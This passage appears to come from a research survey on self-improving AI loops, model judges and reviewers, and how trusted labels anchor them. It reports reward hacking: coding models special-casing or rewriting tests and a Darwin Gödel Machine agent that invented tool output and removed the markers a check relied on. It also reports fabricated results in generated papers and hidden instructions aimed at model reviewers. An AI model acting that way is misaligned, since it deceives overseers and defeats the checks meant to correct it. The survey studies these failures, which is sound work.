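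At the end of an epoch, the judge with the highest score on the anchor takes over, and the current judge stays if there is a tie. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy, the fifth percentile of the plausible range given the judge's record. A judge that was right on 45 of 50 examples gets about 0.81, while one that was right on 9 of 10 gets 0.64. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because old and new workers can't be compared on scores from different judges. In a comparison run without this deletion, the archive's ranking hardly moved when the judge changed.

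How much can a replacement lose? Let Q(e) be judge e's true score on the anchor, b(e) the estimate, and η the largest error in any estimate. If "new" has the highest estimate and "best" has the highest true score, then

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(best) − η ≥ Q(best) − 2η

The incumbent is one of the candidates, so the new judge is at most 2η worse than the old one. If the estimates can be off by up to 3 points, the system could replace an incumbent that is right 84% of the time with a judge that is right 78% of the time. Losses of this size could add up over several replacements, as small losses can under Guo and colleagues' sealed audit. If the system scores every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and the score cannot fall.

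The bound concerns the anchor alone, and the papers and programs that come out of a loop may look quite unlike the labelled examples.

### Better coders, with little help from the judge

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with the same kind of search using fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, and the coder from the fixed-evaluator search solved 75.0%. Both coders used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which solved 68.8% in a standard harness.

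The coders solved 23 and 21 of only 28 held-out tasks. Both searches also had an external verifier. They scored coders with the benchmark's official tests on 57 other tasks and used the model judge only as a supplement.

The record of that second opinion raises a further doubt. The system changed its code reviewer eleven times, but only three of those changes came before the search produced its winning coder. Every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the official tests, and accepted passing patches at a similar or higher rate. The researchers say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Although each reviewer had beaten its predecessor on trusted labels, they were close to the constant gate in Song and colleagues' theorem.

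So the judge's verdicts probably contributed little to the winning coder. The search may instead have improved the coder by working on the reviewer, since 83% of the accepted code changes touched code that the two shared. The result may also be luck, since the difference was two tasks and each search was run once.

The final reviewer was better. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 47% of the good ones and 19% of the bad ones, while its predecessors had accepted 89% and 85%. In terms of the total variation bound, the two error rates add up to 0.72 for the final reviewer and 0.96 for its predecessors, where 1 is no better than chance. Selecting with trusted labels did eventually produce a judge that could tell good patches from bad ones, but the improvement came late, and this judge rejected more than half of the good patches.

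### Papers that four model reviewers accept

Paper writing is closer to a loop without a verifier. The writer starts as a single model call that receives the title and abstract of a real paper and writes a paper to match. After the search, four model reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The reviewers were a fixed prompt from the makers of the AI Scientist, a published reviewer from an earlier self-improving system, the reviewer that the baseline search had found, and the Red Queen system's own reviewer. The table gives the percentage of papers that each reviewer accepted, with the human-written originals in the first row. Conferences had accepted half of those originals.

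| Papers | Fixed prompt | Published reviewer | Baseline's reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 13 | 25 | 45 | 32 | 28.8 |
| Baseline writer | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen writer, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen writer, best found | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

The average acceptance rate nearly doubled, from 21.8% to 40.5%. The panel included the Red Queen system's own reviewer, but that reviewer isn't responsible for the gain, since the averages without it are 25.7% and 43.7%.

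The larger problem is that all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5. Their different instructions and code made some stricter than others, but they probably shared most of their preferences. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that juries drawn from a single model made nearly identical errors. No human read any of the papers that the four reviewers judged.

The first row makes the gain hard to interpret as better science. The panel accepted the best writer's papers more often than the originals, although the originals reported actual research and the writer had only a title and an abstract, so any results it added were presumably invented. Li and colleagues similarly found that their reviewer preferred papers with made-up results to human ones. The search may have found a writer that explains things well or one that GPT-5.5 favors, and the panel's decisions don't show which.

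In a separate run, the reviewer never changed. By the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the score could not rise any further. When the reviewer was replaced, about 90% were accepted, but these rates don't show which writer was better because each run used its own reviewer. The reviewers are easier to compare because the researchers scored them against human decisions, and replacement raised their accuracy from 78% to 91%.

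### Making the reviewer harder on machine-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of the human papers and between 64% and 86% of the machine-written ones. To correct this kind of leniency, Iacob and colleagues added what they call an adversarial pool. Whenever a new reviewer takes over, the generated papers that the old one had accepted go into the pool, and later candidates earn credit for rejecting them. The score becomes

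Q = ½ × (accuracy on accepted human papers) + ¼ × (accuracy on rejected human papers) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected)

A candidate that correctly classifies 85% of both the accepted and the rejected human papers, but rejects only 20% of the pool, scores 0.69. Another correctly classifies 65% of the accepted papers and 95% of the rejected ones, rejects 75% of the pool, and scores 0.75. The second candidate wins although it is less accurate on the human papers.

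The real system showed a similar trade-off. The reviewer that emerged accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers, so it was about equally strict on both. But it was less accurate than the earlier reviewer on the 100 held-out human papers, 50 of which a conference had accepted. The earlier reviewer accepted 38 of those 50 and 4 of the 50 rejected papers, for an accuracy of 84%. The stricter reviewer accepted 31 and 1, for an accuracy of 80%.

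Equal strictness is also a doubtful target. The stricter reviewer accepted 1 in 50 of the human papers that conferences had rejected, but about 15 in 50 of the machine-written ones. If papers without experiments belong with the rejected ones, the reviewer is still far too lenient. If some of the generated papers are good, the pool mislabels them, because no person judged the papers in it. Each counts as a rejection simply because a machine wrote it and an earlier reviewer liked it. If the loop eventually wrote a sound paper, that label would train the reviewer to reject it.

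The anchor contains only human papers, so it gives a reviewer no practice on the generated papers it will judge. The pool does fill that gap, but a sample of generated papers that people had graded would fill it without the guesswork. The sample could be small, since the system needs it only when it replaces a judge.

### Proofs with and without the system's own grader

In the proof experiment, a prover wrote solutions to 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three model graders marked them from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for the baseline search and 4.07 for a fixed prover that human engineers designed. One of the graders evolved together with the Red Queen prover. Without that grader's marks, the averages are 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08, so the evolved prover only matched the human-designed one.

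The difference comes from how many solutions each grader gave full marks. All three graders gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built prover's 20 solutions. For the Red Queen prover, its own grader gave full marks to 12 solutions, and the other two gave them to 8 and 9.

The prover may have learned to satisfy that grader in particular, or the grader may recognise sound proofs that the others mark down. It did better than the fixed graders on a set of proofs with human marks, and one of its evolved changes was to credit correct proofs that cite standard results briefly. With 20 problems, either explanation fits, and chance might account for part of the gap. A mathematician could tell which is right by reading the few proofs on which the graders disagree.

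Unlike the prover, the grader can be checked against human marks. In a further comparison on 548 human-marked proofs, using a smaller model, the full system's grader gave exactly the human mark 67.3% of the time. A control that let the prover and grader code evolve but kept the search's judge fixed reached 65.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Trusted labels seem to matter more here than replacing the judge during the run.

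### Training the coder and the tester together

A judge can also change through training. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes CURE, in which one model learns to write programs and tests at the same time. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and the system runs every program on every test, including a few trusted tests that come with the problem.

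A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. The trusted tests also sort the programs into correct and wrong ones, and a model-written test is rewarded for separating the two groups. If it accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the other 10 gets 7, one that accepts everything gets 0, and one that rejects a correct program and accepts 8 wrong ones gets −8.

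A simpler reward, without the zero for passing everything, gave a point to any test that all the correct programs passed. This encouraged permissive tests. After 100 steps of training with the simpler reward, wrong programs got past valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

Wang and colleagues derive the full reward from a condition for tests to be useful in choosing among programs. Let p be the share of model-written tests that are valid, a the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and b the chance that it passes an invalid one. They assume that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, so it passes a share p of all tests. A wrong program passes a share pa + (1 − p)b. The difference is

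μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, the correct program almost surely gets the higher score once there are enough tests. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong choice more certain. The range function from the start of this report is the extreme case. Every test the model writes contains the misreading, so p is 0. The faulty program passes them all, so b is 1 and μ is −1.

On average, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models solved 5.3 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than the models they started from. When the models used their own tests to choose among 16 programs, the gain was 9.0 points. The share of valid tests rose by 37.8 points, which accounts for much of the difference between the two gains.

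CURE needs no reference solutions, so the paper correctly describes it as working without ground-truth code. But trusted tests set the programs' rewards and decide which programs count as correct, so CURE, like *ReVeal*, has an anchor in every training step.

Another experiment comes closer to doing without an anchor. A 4-billion-parameter model that had finished CURE training wrote the tests, and those tests alone supplied the rewards to train a different, 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. However, the tester no longer changed during this stage, so it worked like a fixed outside judge that had been trained with trusted tests. The researchers name training both sides without labels as a next step, and the self-confirming gate could appear in that arrangement.

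### Ten trusted examples

Many loops lack trusted tests for thousands of problems. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a judge using only ten trusted items. The judge combines small detectors, each looking for one kind of flaw. A search adds, revises and removes detectors so that their combined verdict agrees with the ten items and also with a consensus over unlabelled outputs. They audit the resulting judge on a second trusted set that the search never reads. Meanwhile, another loop improves the agent's skills, using the changing judge as its score.

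They tested the method on Python problems, database queries and written reports, and measured how much the agent improved on held-out tasks. The gain was 88% to 110% of what the same skill loop achieved when its score came from the true answers or, where there were none, from the best available rubric. This is encouraging given how small the anchor was.

The second trusted set is important because ten labels are easy to match by luck. If the labels are yes or no, a detector that guesses at random matches all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so a search through several thousand combinations would probably find a few useless ones that fit perfectly.

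When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on trusted items, the judge collapsed into a detector that carried no information. Removing the process that revises and retires detectors did not cause this collapse. In the terms of Song and colleagues' theorem, the collapse would be a failed gate. The consensus constraint alone offers little protection against it, because detectors that never flag anything always agree with one another.

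Even with the safeguards, the agent's skills came to exploit the rubric for written reports. A separate judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed the problem. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the improved agent's reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs in which it had a preference. Reports have no correct answer to check against, so the 77% figure rests on a judge's preferences. The judge that caught the problem had the same advantage as the fresh judge in the essay experiment, because the loop had not used its verdicts for selection.

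## Records from working systems

Controlled experiments count every run, but nobody does this for systems in use. A case report shows that a failure can happen, and often how, but it doesn't show how common the failure is, because people publish the runs that surprised them. Public records of code changes cover tens of thousands of cases, but only changes that somebody submitted. The agents, projects and people in these records also vary at the same time, so it is hard to tell why two groups differ.

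Outsiders can seldom supply what the published records leave out. Of 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. For many systems, the record comes mostly from the people who built them. The AI Scientist is an exception, because outsiders have run it and human reviewers have judged its papers.

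### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked on the AI Scientist for a year and a half before its final publication. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) described a successor that needs no starting code, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covered both versions in *Nature*.

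In the 2024 version, a person supplies a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model. A language model proposes ideas, rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the literature to drop those that resemble published work. A coding assistant then runs up to five experiments, keeps notes and fills in a conference paper template. Each paper costs less than $15 to produce.

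A reviewer built on GPT-4o grades the text of the resulting paper under the NeurIPS guidelines. It returns scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and the paper overall, along with lists of strengths and weaknesses and a decision. It writes five reviews, which the model then merges in the role of area chair.

In the full design, these reviews inform the next round of ideas. The researchers skipped that step to save time, so in these runs the reviewer only graded finished papers. The average review score did not fall, and nothing suggests that the reviewer's feedback would have helped.

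### Checking the reviewer against conference decisions

To validate the reviewer, the researchers had it judge papers whose ICLR decisions were public. The first study used 500 papers from 2022. The *Nature* study, whose reviewer ran on a newer model, o4-mini, used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a further set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. The human benchmark is the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2021.

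Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right, so rejecting everything scores 50%.

| Reviewer | Papers | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, own decision | ICLR 2022 | 4% | 76% | 60% |
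| GPT-4o, pass mark of 6 | ICLR 2022 | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own decision | ICLR 2022 | 95% | 0% | 52% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The 2024 paper reports that GPT-4o was 70% accurate when it decided for itself which papers to accept, compared with 73% for people. Rejecting every paper would have been 59% accurate. GPT-4o rejected three quarters of the papers that the conference had accepted. With a pass mark of 6, its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were more balanced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly everything and needed a pass mark of 8, so a threshold that suits one model can be useless for another.

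The *Nature* reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, but it errs in the opposite direction, accepting about half of the 2025 papers that the conference rejected. Accepting bad work is usually the worse error in a loop. If one draft in ten is good, then out of 100 drafts the model would accept about 8 good ones and 47 bad ones, while a human committee would accept about 5 good ones and 15 bad ones. Good drafts would make up 15% of the model's acceptances and 24% of the committee's.

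Lu and colleagues also report that the reviewer has a higher F1 than people, with 0.67 on the 2025 papers against 0.49 for the human committee at NeurIPS. Much of this gap comes from the samples, because F1 rises with the share of papers that deserve acceptance. That share was 44% in the 2025 sample and about a quarter at NeurIPS. Random decisions scored 0.48 on the 2025 sample, almost as high as the committee's score. If a quarter of the papers had been acceptable, the reviewer's two error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.49, the same as the committee's.

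A comparison in the 2024 paper has a similar problem. The model's marks correlated at 0.18 with the average of the human marks, while two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14. The researchers conclude that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than reviewers agree with one another. But an average is less noisy than a single mark, and so easier to agree with. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one of them should correlate with the average of three others at

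0.14 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.14) / 3] ≈ 0.21

which is slightly better than the model did.

These checks used only papers written by people, so they don't test how the reviewer behaves on generated papers, which are the ones it grades in the system. Li and colleagues' reviewer also did respectably on conference papers, but then preferred papers with invented results.

### What people found in the generated papers

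Lu and colleagues read one of the 2024 papers closely. It proposed a change to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data. The main results matched the experiment logs, but the paper contained errors. It described a layer as enlarging the input, but the code used only two of the layer's four outputs, so the input was not enlarged. It also named graphics processors that the system had not used, and it reported a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower is better on that measure.

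The model reviewer gave this paper a 5 and rejected it, mostly for general reasons such as simple datasets and too little theory. It asked for more detail about the layer but did not find the error. The researchers note that finding the paper's real shortcomings takes some knowledge of the field.

On the same diffusion task, the 38 papers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed averaged 3.8, and the best scored 6, about the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper. The claim that the system can write papers good enough for a top conference, as judged by its own reviewer, is therefore about the best papers from large batches, whose scores are the most likely to be lucky. Some runs hit the time limit on experiments, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up its code.

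Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently ran the system on the topic of reducing energy use in recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They supplied two ideas and the system proposed ten. Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments. The system's novelty check accepted well-known ideas as new, including micro-batching, a standard way to train a model on a few examples at a time. One experiment meant to save energy raised accuracy but used more computing power. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers, and some had missing figures or placeholder text where the conclusions belonged.

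Beel and colleagues compared the system's papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they were impressed that each needed only $6 to $15 and 3.5 hours of human work. When they gave the system's reviewer ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four that human reviewers had accepted. This is consistent with GPT-4o's strictness when it makes the accept-or-reject decision itself.

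Their evaluation covers one topic and one model, GPT-4o, which was not the best model for writing papers with the system. In the makers' diffusion runs, GPT-4o produced 16 papers from 41 ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 38 from 49. Current models would make far fewer coding errors. It is less clear that a newer reviewer would detect an invented number, because it would still be given only the paper.

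*FARS* (2026) describes a later system that produces papers at scale. It reports that the system's makers dealt with this problem by hiring experts to review the papers and checking each paper against the files behind it. They did this because current automated reviewers are not designed to detect made-up citations or methods that differ from the code.

When a model reviewer screens papers first, people can catch only its false acceptances. *MLReplicate* (2026) compared six automated research systems this way. The automated review accepted ten papers, five from Agent Laboratory and none from AI Scientist-v2. The paper attributes v2's result mainly to the quality of its writing. Three people then reviewed each of the ten accepted papers, so they would not have seen a sound result that the automated review rejected for clumsy prose.

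### Three papers at a human-reviewed workshop

Version 2 uses model judges inside its loop. It grows a tree of experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main research, and ablations. One model chooses which experiment to refine, based on metrics, training behaviour and plot quality. Another marks experiments with unclear or misleading plots as faulty. At the end of each stage, a model picks one experiment for the next stage to build on. The system then repeats that experiment with different random seeds. The repeats give the paper valid error bars, but because they come after the choice, they do not undo a lucky selection.

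With the organisers' consent, the developers submitted three of the system's manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. The reviewers knew that machines had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones. One manuscript tested a penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and found no significant benefit. It scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The other two manuscripts fell short of acceptance.

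This was the first time a fully machine-written paper had passed human peer review, but the workshop accepted 70% of its papers, compared with 32% for the main conference. If each of the three manuscripts had had a 70% chance, one or none would have passed about 22% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with papers of average workshop quality or somewhat worse.

People on the team also helped with the selection. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three partly by checking that the code ran and implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues argue that this only saved money, since the system would have produced the same papers among others. It would have, but without people, its own judges would have had to pick those three from the rest.

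Yamada and colleagues found that the paper that passed review did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, that its datasets might overlap, and that some of its figure captions were wrong. They judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

Human reviewers miss a great deal in human-written papers too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Models can now do better on such tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the test does not show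 how many sound papers these systems would fault.

The *Nature* paper also uses its reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist. The average score rose with newer models and larger experiment trees, and the latest papers approach the borderline for workshop acceptance. Using the reviewer for comparison is safer than using it for selection, because the reviewer had no part in producing the papers, like the fresh judge in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment. But workshop reviewers saw only three papers, so the trend could partly reflect newer models writing prose that o4-mini scores higher.

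### Agents4Science

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 conference that used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Every paper needed an AI system as its main author, though people could be co-authors. Of 315 submissions, 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the model reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

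The organisers had tuned the reviewers' shared instructions on past ICLR papers to match human marks. The three models still differed widely.

| Reviewer | Average mark, 253 papers | Average distance from the human mark, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's distance of 2.73 is more than half the scale's five-point range. If its marks were nearly always the higher ones, the human average on these 79 papers cannot have been above about 3.3, since Gemini could not award more than 6. The models' average for each of the same papers was at least 4. Selection would produce a gap in this direction, because the papers that went forward were the ones the models had marked most generously.

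The distances do not show which model ranks papers best, since a reviewer that is equally generous to every paper can still put them in the right order. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists the model scores and any human scores for every submission, so anyone could work out the rankings for the papers that people read. No human expert scored the other 174.

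Gemini also gave the most clearly flattering review, which called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless". The human expert thought that the paper's experiments were unfinished or that it reported only the favourable ones. Other model reviews were useful. One flagged a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three models flagged a paper whose abstract did not match its content.

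The organisers used two programs to check the papers in addition to the reviewers. One searched the web for every cited reference and flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers. Some flagged references may be real works that the search missed, but Bianchi and colleagues conclude that invented references are still widespread. The other program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Both checks need few resources and look for problems that a model reviewer reading for quality may well overlook.

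The model reviewers in that conference are a year old, and newer ones may judge better. But a newer reviewer could still score its own output above better human work. A loop that started from good human work and used such a reviewer for selection could replace that work with something worse in the first round.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, several of the AI Scientist's makers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues), a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of versions, scores each on coding benchmarks and builds new versions from earlier ones. Its main results come from the benchmarks' own tests, so it had an external verifier for coding.

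In a side experiment, the researchers used the system to try to fix a different fault. The agent sometimes falsely claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, and made up the output. The researchers built a check that used special markers in the agent's records to tell real tool use from invented tool use. One version of the agent reached a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, although the researchers had told it not to tamper with them. Without the markers, the check could not detect invented results, so the agent could go on producing them.

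The researchers found the trick because the archive keeps every change, so they could trace how the score had risen. The agent could not change the check, but it could edit code that handled the evidence the check used. The official SWE-bench checker had a similar weakness. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that hiding or locking the scoring code is not enough when the system being scored produces the data that the code reads.

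### What developers disclose

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document from February 2025 that describes the model's tests and known faults, reports that the model sometimes special-cased tests when it worked as a coding agent. Most often it returned the expected values directly, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its output. It usually tried to write a general solution first and resorted to special-casing after repeated failures. Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during training.

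In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described similar behaviour in a reasoning model that was still in training. The model found ways to end a program before all the tests had run, or to make the testing software skip them. These cases are close to pure self-improvement loops, because training rewarded whatever passed. Three months after its first report, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that these models hard-coded about two thirds less often, on average, than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

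A relative fall like this shows that a developer can reduce the behaviour, but it doesn't reliably show how common the behaviour is in use. The company chooses the tasks and designs many of them to provoke cheating, and a later card may use different ones. Outside organisations such as Gray Swan provide the most comparable figures for the newest models.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card reports that the model began to special-case the tests after repeatedly failing them. A loop that keeps asking for another attempt until the tests pass creates these repeated failures.

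### Tests in pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that other developers can review before it is added. Many coding agents leave traces in their pull requests, such as a branch name or a co-author line, so researchers can find the agents' work on GitHub.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. Overall, 1,983 pull requests added tests, 1,500 modified existing ones, and 812 did both. For a smaller group of merged pull requests, the researchers ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes. The agent's tests executed additional lines of the new code in 23 of 64 Java cases and 136 of 605 Python cases. In the rest, they either repeated what existing tests did or tested something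 else.

In the Java pull requests whose tests brought no gain, and where existing tests had not already covered every new line, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. This looks suspicious, but the deletions come from at most 41 pull requests, and deleting a test can be proper. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study which found that human developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test had been removed.

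The study by Milanese and colleagues, the largest of its kind, compares pull requests made with and without an agent's help. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 had an agent's help. An earlier study by the same team had found that agents more often added tests, while people more often modified or deleted them. The new study found the same pattern within individual projects and for changes of the same size. Pull requests made with an agent's help had 1.5 to 1.6 times higher odds of adding a test, about a quarter to a third lower odds of modifying one, and between a quarter and a half lower odds of deleting one.

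Across all projects, agents and people changed tests about equally often, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests. Within a typical project, agents changed them more often, in 55.0% of pull requests compared with 45.8% for people. This difference does not show in the overall figures because agents did more of their work in projects that test less.

### How common test weakening is in practice

Judging by these figures, wholesale deletion of tests by agents appears uncommon in accepted work. Milanese and colleagues also looked for a more specific sign of weakening, modified tests that had lost every explicit check. This was true of 458 tests modified in agent-supported pull requests (0.79%), compared with 0.49% of the tests that people modified. At most 2.5% of the agent-supported pull requests contained such a case, counting only tests that the researchers' software could trace.

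The higher rate for agents may mean little, because the losses are concentrated in a few projects. A statistical model that compares agents and people within each project estimates that agents remove all checks less often in a typical project, but more often in about a fifth of projects. Some cases may be harmless because the check moved into another function. The researchers conclude that their data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

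The measure also misses the most common form of weakening in ImpossibleBench, which was changing the expected result. It counts such an edit as one check removed and one added, the same as a legitimate correction. Agents added or rewrote checks in modified tests more often than people did, in 23.5% of cases against 19.6%, but the count does not distinguish stricter checks from looser ones. Special-casing does not change the test files, so a study of test changes cannot detect it.

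A test can also lose its value without being edited. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour, because the agents relied on failures to guide their repairs. The finding that agents modify fewer tests is therefore only partly reassuring, since some of the tests they left alone may have needed changing.

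Merged pull requests contain only the finished changes that someone accepted, so they omit any test that an agent weakened and later restored, and any weakened test that a developer rejected. It is uncertain how strict the review was, since half of the agent-supported pull requests merged within 0.6 hours, against 9.7 hours for the others, and the typical project had three contributors.

The low rate in merged pull requests and the high rates in experiments such as ImpossibleBench can both be right. In those experiments no honest program could pass the tests, while a developer who meets a wrong test can correct it, change the request or give up. A self-improvement loop without an external verifier has nobody to do that. When one of its own tests is wrong, its agent is in nearly the same position as the agents in the experiments, so the rate in merged pull requests probably underestimates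 the rate in such a loop.
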